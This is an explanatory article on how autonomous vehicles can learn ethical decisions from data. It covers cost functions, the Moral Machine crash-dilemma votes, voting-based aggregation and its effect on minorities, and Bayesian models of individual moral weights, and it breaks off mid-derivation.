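# Machine learning approaches to ethical decision-making in autonomous systems

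## How a machine can learn to make moral choices

Machine ethics is the study, in computer science and moral philosophy, of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. Early researchers mostly wrote moral rules into software by hand. Other designers have the machine learn from data, such as survey votes, examples rated by people, crash records, and recordings of ordinary driving. Much of this work concerns autonomous vehicles, which use software to perceive the road and choose their movements without a human driver.

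### A car behind a bicycle

Driving software makes moral choices in ordinary traffic, as well as in the imagined crash dilemmas that press coverage tends to start from, where every option harms someone. Suppose an autonomous vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road while cars approach in the other lane. It can stay behind at the cyclist's pace, which delays its passenger and builds a queue. It can pass with a wide gap, which brings it closer to the oncoming cars. Or it can keep well clear of the cars and pass about an arm's length from the cyclist. Probably nobody gets hurt in any of these cases, but each option divides the delay and the danger differently.

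*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent that describes a vehicle travelling between a large truck and a small car on a motorway. The vehicle shifts slightly towards the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. A human driver makes such a choice once, but software repeats it in every vehicle that runs it. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having agreed to it.

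Experts on automated vehicles disagree about the bicycle case. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 experts a variant in which the opposite lane is empty but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing, and the passenger has to get to a meeting. They asked the experts what would happen next. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited traffic law and safety. Those who expected it to pass gave more varied reasons, including punctuality, comfort and the chance that an impatient driver would take back control. One thought that refusing to pass beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers. Some experts distinguished what the car would do from what it should do, and only the expert with a background in law said outright that it should stay behind.

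Philosophers distinguish descriptive claims, which are about what people judge or do, from normative claims, which are about what ought to be done. For example, "Most drivers would pass here" is a descriptive claim that enough dashcam footage could settle, while "The car should pass here" is normative. Votes and recordings provide descriptive facts, so a designer who trains a machine on them needs another reason to think the machine will act rightly.

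### The parts of the driving software

The classical design for a self-driving vehicle is a chain of modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The perception module uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to identify what is on the road, such as one bicycle and three oncoming cars, and to determine where each object is and how fast it is moving. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The motion planner then chooses the vehicle's trajectory for the next few seconds, which is a path with a speed at each point. A control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands.

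Many planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories, such as staying behind a bicycle, passing it wide or passing it close, and score each one with a formula called a cost function. The vehicle follows the trajectory with the lowest score. Most of the moral choice therefore depends on that formula, but some of it depends on how the vehicle predicts the cyclist's movements. If the prediction module predicts that cyclists will ride in perfectly straight lines, a close pass gets a low score even under a cautious formula.

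Several companies have since moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one jointly trained model turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla removed thousands of lines of handwritten code when it made the change in 2024. The amount of room such a car leaves a cyclist results from the model's training, not from a value that an engineer entered.

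### Fitting a formula to people's choices

A learning program starts from examples. Suppose a designer shows several hundred people pairs of options for the bicycle scene and records which they prefer. Each option, called an alternative, is given to the program as a feature vector, a list of numbers describing it. In this simplified example, the two numbers are the car's delay in seconds and the number of metres by which the gap to the cyclist falls short of 1.5. The program then fits a preference model, a formula that predicts which alternative people will choose. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the alternative's utility, a score that need not measure anybody's welfare.

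Fitting means adjusting the weights until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Say it arrives at −0.05 for each second of delay and −4 for each missing metre (both numbers are invented). Waiting 20 seconds behind the cyclist then has a utility of −1. Passing at once with half a metre missing has a utility of −2. A standard formula turns the difference into a probability:

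P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_wait − U_pass)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73

The model predicts that people would choose to wait about 73 percent of the time. Its weights also imply that ten centimetres of the cyclist's room is equal in value to eight seconds of the passenger's time. None of the respondents stated that equivalence, and some might be uncomfortable with it.

The last step is to test the formula on examples that were not used to fit it, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can reproduce every answer it was fitted to and still predict new ones badly.

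Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, fitted a formula of this kind to data from a German virtual reality experiment. The 201 people who completed it had to choose between two lanes as they drove towards male figures of different ages, in varying numbers, one of them kneeling. Sivill described the outcomes with six features, including infancy, old age and the driver's own survival, and reached a predictive accuracy of 82 percent. Neural networks, which end-to-end driving systems use, have far more weights but are fitted in much the same way. When the examples are recordings of human driving, the program fits its weights to what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

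### Rules from above, judgements from below

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach named the two ways of building an ethical machine "top-down" and "bottom-up", terms that researchers still use. A top-down designer writes software from a moral theory or a set of rules, such as never crossing a solid line or never passing a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare. A bottom-up designer supplies examples of judgements or behaviour and lets the machine find the pattern. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that most were top-down and a little under a quarter mixed the two approaches. Handwritten rules let engineers predict what the machine will do and, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out, check it with methods that computer scientists have long used to verify programs.

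One reason to use learning is that a top-down designer has to pick an ethical theory, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes, and would add up the danger and delay to everyone on the road. A deontologist judges it by rules and duties, and might hold that a passenger's hurry never justifies endangering a cyclist who gains nothing from the manoeuvre. Sivill links the shift of attention towards bottom-up methods to this unresolved dispute. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that experts in ethics are themselves sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions, so consulting them does not help much either.

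The other, more practical reason is that rules cannot list every situation. A rule against crossing a solid line needs an exception for a broken-down van and another for a police officer waving traffic around a crash. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that amending a rule for each exception makes it extremely long. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* gives the example of a car that runs a stop sign because the vehicle behind it has lost its brakes. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem and say that engineers may spend years adding special provisions for rare events that human drivers handle by intuition. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company dropped its modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult," according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

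Learning may not fully solve the first problem, because it replaces disagreement among philosophers with disagreement among respondents. Human moral judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) concludes that a learning system can at best predict a subset of them. Someone must also curate the examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents a language model called Delphi, describes its approach as bottom-up and descriptive, and defends learning from people at large rather than from moral authorities, provided that the set of examples is large and carefully curated.

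### Four places where a moral judgement enters

Designers keep a good deal of influence over a machine that learns. Their moral judgements, or other people's, can enter through the features, the labels or votes, the weights in a cost function, and the reward.

A formula can respond only to what its features describe. The invented survey above recorded nothing about the oncoming drivers, so no pattern of answers could have given their safety any weight. Sometimes designers leave a feature out on purpose. Goodall imagines an automated car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the software minimises harm, it will always choose the rider with the helmet, which many people would find unfair. One remedy is to leave helmets out of the calculation. Other omissions look less deliberate. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises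 recent motion planners for counting risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. In the newest systems, the training process finds the features. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that good driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." That may well be true, but learned features also make it harder for an outsider to find out whether, say, a cyclist's age affects how much room the car gives her.

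Labels are the answers attached to the examples, such as a vote, a rating or, in recorded driving, what the driver did. Someone decides whose answers to collect and how to word the question, and asking what the car would do is different from asking what it should do. If the drivers in a set of recordings squeeze past cyclists whenever a car is coming, a model trained to imitate them will do the same. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that imitation tends to reproduce human-style biases along with human-level skill. Where people disagree, the designer also needs an aggregation method, which combines many people's preferences into one decision. If sixty people mildly prefer passing and forty strongly prefer waiting, a majority vote favours passing, while an average of their utilities may favour waiting.

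The weights in a cost function determine how much each consideration counts relative to the others. *Planning by Simulation* (2024) scores each possible manoeuvre on five terms. Its weights, which are "set by convention," include 1 for keeping up speed, 1.5 for smooth steering and 14 for the collision penalty. An example table in a Google patent, which Goodall reproduces, assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 10 to losing a camera's view. Multiplying each magnitude by the probability of the event gives what engineers call risk. A one-in-100,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian therefore carries the same risk as a one-in-ten chance of losing the camera's view. Goodall cautions that the numbers are only illustrations, but any working system of this type needs some numbers in their place.

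A designer can also decide that no benefit makes up for certain safety failures. The planner in *Mosaic* (2026) multiplies three safety scores, so a trajectory that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall, however quick or comfortable it is. Progress, time to collision and comfort go into a weighted average, where a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Designers make a moral decision when they choose whether getting too close to a cyclist should reduce the overall score to zero or only lower the average, and they can easily make it without noticing.

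In reinforcement learning, moral considerations enter through the reward. An agent learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. The designer awards points for its behavior instead of supplying the right answers, using either a formula or a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe driving systems that first imitate people and are then trained further with rewards for larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. A planner's cost function stays in the vehicle, where an engineer can read and change it, but a reward is used only during training, so an engineer who wants wider gaps around cyclists has to train the system again. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the engineers who chose the objectives should be questioned, since it makes little sense to treat the vehicle as having a moral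 duty.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also uses the bicycle scene as a test. With dense traffic in the opposite lane, the comparison agents steered sideways to get around the cyclist, while EthicAR, the agent that the paper proposes, stayed behind throughout. The paper counts this as the ethical result, which is hard to dispute with that much oncoming traffic. In the video that Suryana and colleagues used, however, the opposite lane was empty, and an expert expected human drivers to find it stupid to stay behind the cyclist.

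### The trolley problem, and the cases that follow

Crash dilemmas come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated. A runaway tram is heading for five people on the track. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead, and most people think this is permissible. In a variant, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man into its path. Many of the same people think this is wrong, although again one person dies and five live. Philosophers vary the details to find out what explains the difference. It may be the use of physical force, or that the man's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect.

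In the vehicle version of the trolley problem, software replaces the person at the switch. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a bicycle suddenly entering the car's lane, so that the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Goodall considers such cases useful for exposing intuitions and stress-testing a proposed strategy, but they allow only two options, fix the outcomes in advance and assume that the vehicle knows everything about its surroundings. A real car could brake and swerve part of the way, and the cyclist might move. But dilemmas are easy to put in a survey, which probably explains why so many attempts to learn morality from data begin with them.

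This section covers seven cases. One system averages votes on crash dilemmas from a website called the Moral Machine, and a Bayesian model infers each person's values from a few answers to similar questions. Two projects, treated as one case, rank kidney patients and food donations by learned priorities. The other four are a motion planner that divides risk by formula, driving agents trained by reward, language models that judge crash dilemmas, and commercial robotaxis, which learn from ordinary driving. Together, the cases cover all four entry points and a wide range of data, from opinions about imaginary crashes to miles on real streets. The kidney and food projects don't involve traffic, but they are included because someone always has to decide who comes first and can't dismiss the dilemma as far-fetched. Robotaxis are included because they already overtake cyclists on real streets, although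 their makers seldom present what they do as ethics.

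## Averaging the votes of 1.3 million people on crash dilemmas

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom an autonomous vehicle should kill when it cannot save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues opened it in June 2016 to find out what the public expects of such vehicles, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). A partly overlapping team used 18 million answers from the site to build a program that makes the choice itself. The program fits a preference model to each visitor and averages the results.

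### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

A visitor to the site sees a car whose brakes have failed and two pictures of what could happen next. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. Or it can swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they think the car should choose. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows which characters the visitor spared and sacrificed most often.

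The site fills each group with one to five characters from a list of 20 types, which includes a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a male athlete, a criminal and a dog. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test six factors, twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The site also randomly varies three more factors, for nine in all: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

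For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varied. Visitors most strongly favoured people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The probability of survival was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. One of the two groups has to die, so visitors saved the young in roughly three out of four such choices. They only weakly preferred pedestrians to passengers and staying on course to swerving.

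The preference for the young conflicted with the only official guidance at the time, a German ethics commission's 2017 ruling that vehicles must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they do not conclude that the commission should have followed the public.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Both men and women favoured sparing women, for example, but the preference was somewhat stronger among women.

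Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and the physically fit. Respondents in all three clusters gave similar weight to sparing pedestrians who cross legally.

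Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors treated characters of high and low status more unequally. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, they were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. These correlations suggest that the answers reflect real features of the respondents' societies, which was uncertain for a game that spread virally. A machine trained on the answers would therefore reflect some of those conditions as well as the respondents' moral views. The visitors also selected themselves, so Awad and colleagues advise policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

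### Cars that people approve of and would not buy

Three of the site's designers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, already had reason to be careful about such answers. Their paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which appeared in *Science* the following year, reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one.

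Another survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with a family member. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as moral. They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

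Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like the others to drive the self-sacrificing car. A government could require such cars by law, but most participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. If people behaved that way, the law could cause more deaths by keeping them in human-driven cars, which are more dangerous. It is far from certain that they would, since nobody in the surveys was spending money and autonomous vehicles were hardly on sale in 2015.

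What a machine learns from votes can depend on which question the voters were asked. The Moral Machine asks, "What should the self-driving car do?", which is close to the question about morality that participants answered generously. If the site had asked the same visitors which car they would buy for their family, it might have collected quite different votes, and a program would have fitted those just as readily.

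### Four steps from votes to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose using people's opinions in place of the principles that ethicists cannot agree on. The car would choose by a simulated vote among models of the voters, but only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had left the choice open.

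In the first step, people compare pairs of alternatives. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. A feature vector of 23 numbers describes each alternative. Twenty count the victims of each character type, and the other three record the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The second step fits a preference model to each voter separately. The voter's weights form a list, β, and the utility of an alternative x is the weighted sum β·x plus a random error. The error allows for the fact that people do not always answer alike. It follows a bell curve with a variance of one half, so the difference between two errors has a variance of 1, and the model predicts:

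P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If x and z have equal scores, the probability that the voter chooses x is 0.5. If x leads by 1, it is 0.84. The program finds the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the β that makes the voter's recorded answers most probable. To do this, it maximises the sum of log Φ(β·(x − z)) over all the answers, where x is the alternative the voter chose and z is the one they rejected. The sum has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can find the weights for more than a million people.

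The third step averages the weights of all the voters. A car has only a split second before a crash, too little time to run 1.3 million models, so the designers combine them in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the plain average is the single model whose utilities come closest to the average of the voters' own utilities. Each voter counts equally, so a country's influence depends on how many of its people used the website. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125.

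In the last step, the car calculates the score of each available alternative with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the averaging does. Suppose there are three voters and only three features: the number of children killed, the number of adults killed, and how many of the dead are passengers. If the car stays on course, it kills two adult pedestrians, which gives the feature vector (0, 2, 0). If it swerves, it kills a child riding in it, which gives (1, 0, 1).

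| Voter | Child | Adult | Passenger | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Probability of preferring to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.58 |
| Ben | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.54 |
| Chloe | −2.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 0.07 |
| Average weights | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.34 |

Ana and Ben lean towards swerving, so a majority vote would favour it two to one. But the car stays on course and kills the two adults, because Chloe's large weight on children outweighs their preferences in the average. Under maximum likelihood, large weights come from consistent answers and don't measure how strongly a voter feels. A voter who saves the child every time gets a large weight on children, while one who clicks erratically gets weights near zero and hardly affects the average.

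### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

The designers call the last step an election, though it hardly looks like one, because of a theorem about a long-standing problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts only first places. A Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals an alternative beats head to head. A designer who had to pick one of these rules would be making another contestable choice.

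A huge imaginary electorate drawn from the averaged model shows why they agree here. Each voter starts from the same average scores, adds a random error to each score and ranks the alternatives by the result. If alternative A has a higher average score than B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped, because the errors follow the same bell curve for every alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues then say that A "swap-dominates" B.

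If a voting rule elected B and not A, we could take the rankings that put A above B and swap the two in just enough of them to use up A's surplus. B has only moved up and A has only moved down, so A still loses under any rule in which moving up never hurts an alternative. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats all alternatives alike must now elect A. This is a contradiction, so no rule with these two properties can elect B without also electing A. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other common rules have both properties. They therefore all include the alternative with the highest average score among the winners, and the car can choose by computing that score instead of running the election.

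The model also prevents one kind of inconsistency. Suppose half of a real electorate ranks five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Counting each half as one ballot, a Borda count elects x over y by 6 points to 5. If u and v, which had no chance of winning, drop out, it elects y. A car that behaved like this would choose differently between the same two outcomes depending on which other manoeuvres were available. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that neither Borda nor Copeland can produce this inconsistency under the averaged model.

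However, the voting rules agree only because of the third step. It creates an imaginary electorate in which everybody has the same weights and people differ only through random error, whereas real voters differ in their convictions. In the table above, the averaged model describes an electorate in which 66 percent prefer to stay on course, although two of the three people it represents prefer to swerve. Voting rules can still disagree when applied to the real 1.3 million people. Noothigattu and colleagues mention that a mixture of several models could represent the voters more faithfully, but that the theorem's framework would then no longer apply.

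### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the fitting step on synthetic data. They invented 20 voters with known weights on ten features, used those weights to generate answers, and fitted new weights to the answers alone. They then ran a Borda count over five alternatives, once with the true weights and once with the fitted ones. The two counts had the same winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent of the time with 100.

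The real data are harder to learn from than the synthetic data. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave about 14 answers each, too few to determine the model's 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would usually reproduce a voter's choices perfectly. When the designers repeated the synthetic test with 20 features, agreement after 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 percent. But a larger electorate helps, because individual errors partly cancel. With ten features, doubling the number of invented voters to 40 raised agreement from 84.3 to 89.3 percent.

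The researchers could not run this test on the real voters because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together, so they tested only the averaging step. For each of 3,000 test dilemmas, they drew voters at random, used each voter's fitted model to rank the alternatives, and combined the rankings with a Borda count. The averaged model chose the same winner as the Borda count in 98.2 percent of the dilemmas with two alternatives and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

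These numbers measure how closely two ways of summarising the same fitted models agree. The agreement would be just as high if both were equally wrong about the people. The test did not check any predictions against the answers real visitors gave, or against what a car ought to do. Even a better test would not show whether a vote could ever settle what a car ought to do.

The test does show that averaging loses little information about the modelled voters, but the three voters above illustrate how it can lose some. With the values in the table, the mean probability of preferring to swerve is 0.40, so a count of sampled votes would choose to stay, as the averaged weights do. If Ana and Ben each favoured swerving by 0.6, instead of by 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the mean probability would rise to 0.506 and the count would narrowly favour swerving, while the averaged weights would still favour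 staying by 0.1. Such mismatches, along with some sampling error, could account for the remaining 1.8 percent.

### A minority that wins less than its share

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging affects people whose values differ from the majority's. They simplify the population to a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. They then calculate how often the minority's choice prevails when the two groups prefer different alternatives. A minority of 30 percent wins fewer than 30 percent of these disputes.

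The reason is geometric. Think of each group's weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters for the group's choices, because doubling every weight leaves every ranking as it was, and Feffer and colleagues give both arrows a length of 1. If two arrows point almost the same way, the groups agree about nearly everything. If they point in opposite directions, the groups agree about nothing. When the pairs of alternatives differ in random directions, the share of pairs that the groups dispute is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies somewhere between the two. The minority wins exactly those disputes in which the average disagrees with the majority, so:

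minority's share of disputes = (angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

If a minority of 30 percent is at 90 degrees to the majority, the majority can be drawn as an arrow of length 0.7 pointing east and the minority as an arrow of length 0.3 pointing north. Their sum extends 0.7 east and 0.3 north, so it points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or about 26 percent.

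At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow points mostly west and cancels part of the majority's. The average points 0.44 east and 0.15 north, only 18.8 degrees from the majority. It has therefore moved 18.8/150, or about 13 percent, of the way toward the minority. The same formula gives the other rows of this table, all for a minority of 30 percent.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all pairs in dispute | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputes that the minority wins |
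|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |

The minority presumably cares most about having a say when it disagrees most with the majority, but that is also when it does worst, and at 180 degrees it never wins.

It is less clear how far this applies to the Moral Machine data, because real alternatives do not differ in random directions and real groups are not uniform. Feffer and colleagues say that they chose the assumptions to expose the mechanism and that the problem persists when opinions vary within groups. But most visitors wanted to save more lives and to put people before pets, and no demographic characteristic reversed a preference, so the angles between the preferences of men and women, or of rich and poor, are probably small. In that case the loss would be nearer the top of the table than the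 bottom.

The groups that should worry a designer are perhaps those that no demographic survey identifies, such as people who agree with the German commission that age must not count. In this model, such a person gives a girl and an elderly woman the same weight, just as someone with no opinion on the matter would. When a choice depends only on age, these voters can shrink the average preference for the young but never reverse it. The model cannot represent their objection that the car should not be making this comparison at all.

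### Exaggerated answers, medians and lotteries

This section has so far assumed that everyone answers honestly. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to do otherwise, because nothing depended on their answers. If a regulator announced that the average would control real cars, voters would have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game in which each group decides which preference vector to report.

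A minority with share α can turn the average by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from whatever the majority reports, which is 25.4 degrees for a minority of 30 percent. The majority has more power, because whatever the minority reports, it can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants. In the 90-degree case, the minority can do no better than report its true arrow, due north. The majority reports an arrow 25.4 degrees south of east. The average then points due east, as the majority wants, and the minority's share of the disputes falls from 26 percent to zero.

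The majority wins all the disputes in every stable outcome of the game, meaning any outcome in which neither group could gain by changing its report. For a minority of 30 percent, stable outcomes exist as long as the groups are less than 154.6 degrees apart. Beyond that, one group could always gain by changing its report again. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups would not need to conspire, because individuals who know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups would each exaggerate in the same way on their own. The game assumes that people report their weights directly. Manipulating a system that infers the weights from clicks on pictures would take more skill, though a campaign group could publish instructions.

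Replacing the mean with a median would limit the effect of a few extreme answers, but Feffer and colleagues think it might be worse. If there are two groups and the members of each share the same weights, the median of each weight is the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

A lottery does better on both counts. The system could pick one person at random and use that person's weights for everyone, which economists call a random dictatorship. The minority's values would then prevail with a probability of 30 percent, in proportion to its size, and nobody would gain by lying. But economists have long called such schemes unattractive because they leave so much to chance and ignore everyone who isn't picked. A lottery would also be hard to defend to a victim's family. And if a single draw covers a whole fleet, there is a 70 percent chance that the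 minority's values have no influence on any vehicle in it.

Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile people with conflicting values, and suggest that people may also need ways to debate one another. Debate might change the votes the system collects, because people would have heard each other's reasons. It is also slow, and 1.3 million people could not do it through a website that collects 13 clicks from each of them.

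Social choice theorists have continued to work on the formulas, partly because developers now train language models in a similar way. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia of the voting system's team, explain that developers usually pool everyone's comparisons of a model's answers and fit one reward model to them. This treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. With unlimited data and an unrestricted formula, the fitted model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore tends to favour answers that nobody much minds over answers that some people love and others reject.

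The formulas used in practice are restricted, which causes further problems. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed that the standard ways of fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons fail basic requirements that theorists place on voting rules. The voting system for cars fits each person separately before averaging, and it passes the simplest requirement, unanimity. If every voter's weights favour x over z, the average does too. But it can fail to follow a majority, as happened with Ana and Ben. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that any reward function meeting certain constraints respects both unanimous preferences and majority winners. That would help Ana and Ben, but not a minority that wants its proportional share. Proportional methods have also been proposed, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment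 under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions one in its related work.

### How the designers answer their critics

Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and raise several objections to it, including that visitors may be ill-informed or may click without thinking. They reply that combining the votes of so many people cancels out much of this noise. This is plausible for careless votes, which push the weights in no particular direction, but averaging preserves any prejudice that most visitors share.

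They accept that 14 answers may be too few to model a voter accurately, and point to a later Bayesian method in which each person's model also uses everyone else's answers. They also mention a food charity whose stakeholders voted in the same type of system. These voters were better informed, and many answered up to 100 comparisons.

They also concede that the data include gender and profession, which are doubtful grounds for deciding who lives, and leave out the probability and severity of injury. They suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the vote wherever those principles do not settle a case. A rule like the German one would be an obvious candidate, and it would forbid the car to act on one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

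In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reply to critics of the website. Three of the five authors had also worked on the voting system. They agree that policy experts should decide on ethical trade-offs rather than a referendum, but they think the experts need to know what the public wants, if only to prepare for its anger. They left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because most visitors would have chosen it and revealed nothing about their priorities. Critics also object that people in a real emergency act differently from how they vote. The authors consider this an advantage, because a manufacturer can program a car to do what people think is best when they are calm, and does not have to copy how a frightened driver would react.

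Awad and colleagues, whose data the voting system uses, write in a footnote that the responses are not "sufficient, on their own, to inform the programming of automated vehicles", because the site limited what visitors could answer and because real dilemmas are about distributing risk. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists, so each would save 80 lives. As with Goodall's truck and small car, the difference between the programs could come entirely from how much room the software gives cyclists. Awad and colleagues say that the votes do not solve this problem, but offer them as a starting point for studying it.

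## Inferring each person's moral values from a few answers

Visitors to the Moral Machine gave too few answers for the voting system to determine each person's weights. A hierarchical Bayesian model helps by treating each person as a member of a group and using other members' answers to help estimate that person's weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) built one for the Moral Machine data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They did not try to combine people's values into one decision, and refer to the voting system for that step.

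### From characters to features

The model first breaks each character into abstract features. A girl counts as young and female, for example, and an elderly man as old and male. Twenty-four numbers describe the characters and circumstances, such as crossing on a red light, and a fixed table of zeros and ones converts them into 18 features. Because characters share features, the model can use a person's answer about a girl to help predict how that person would treat a boy.

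As in the voting system, each person has a weight for each feature, and the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of features. Here the sum covers everyone who survives the outcome. The net utility U of swerving is its utility minus that of staying on course. By the formula from the bicycle example, the probability of swerving is 1 / (1 + e^−U).

Suppose that swerving would save a girl and staying would save a male doctor. A hypothetical respondent has weights of 0.9 for young, 0.3 for female, 0.2 for doctor and zero for male. The girl's weights add up to 1.2 and the doctor's to 0.2, so U, the difference, is 1 and the respondent has a 73 percent probability of swerving.

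### What the group adds

Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of a group's members follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Its mean, which they call the group norm, gives the average weight for each feature. Its covariance matrix records how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to rise and fall together. To estimate one person's weights, the model multiplies how probable the weights make that person's answers by how common such weights are in the group.

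Here is an invented case with a single feature. Dana answers eight dilemmas, each between a child and an adult who are otherwise alike, and saves the child twice. Judging by these answers alone, her weight on youth would be ln(2/6), or −1.10, and she would save the child 25 percent of the time. But the average weight in her group is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Her most probable weight w is then the solution of:

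8 / (1 + e^−w) − 2 = (1 − w) / 1²

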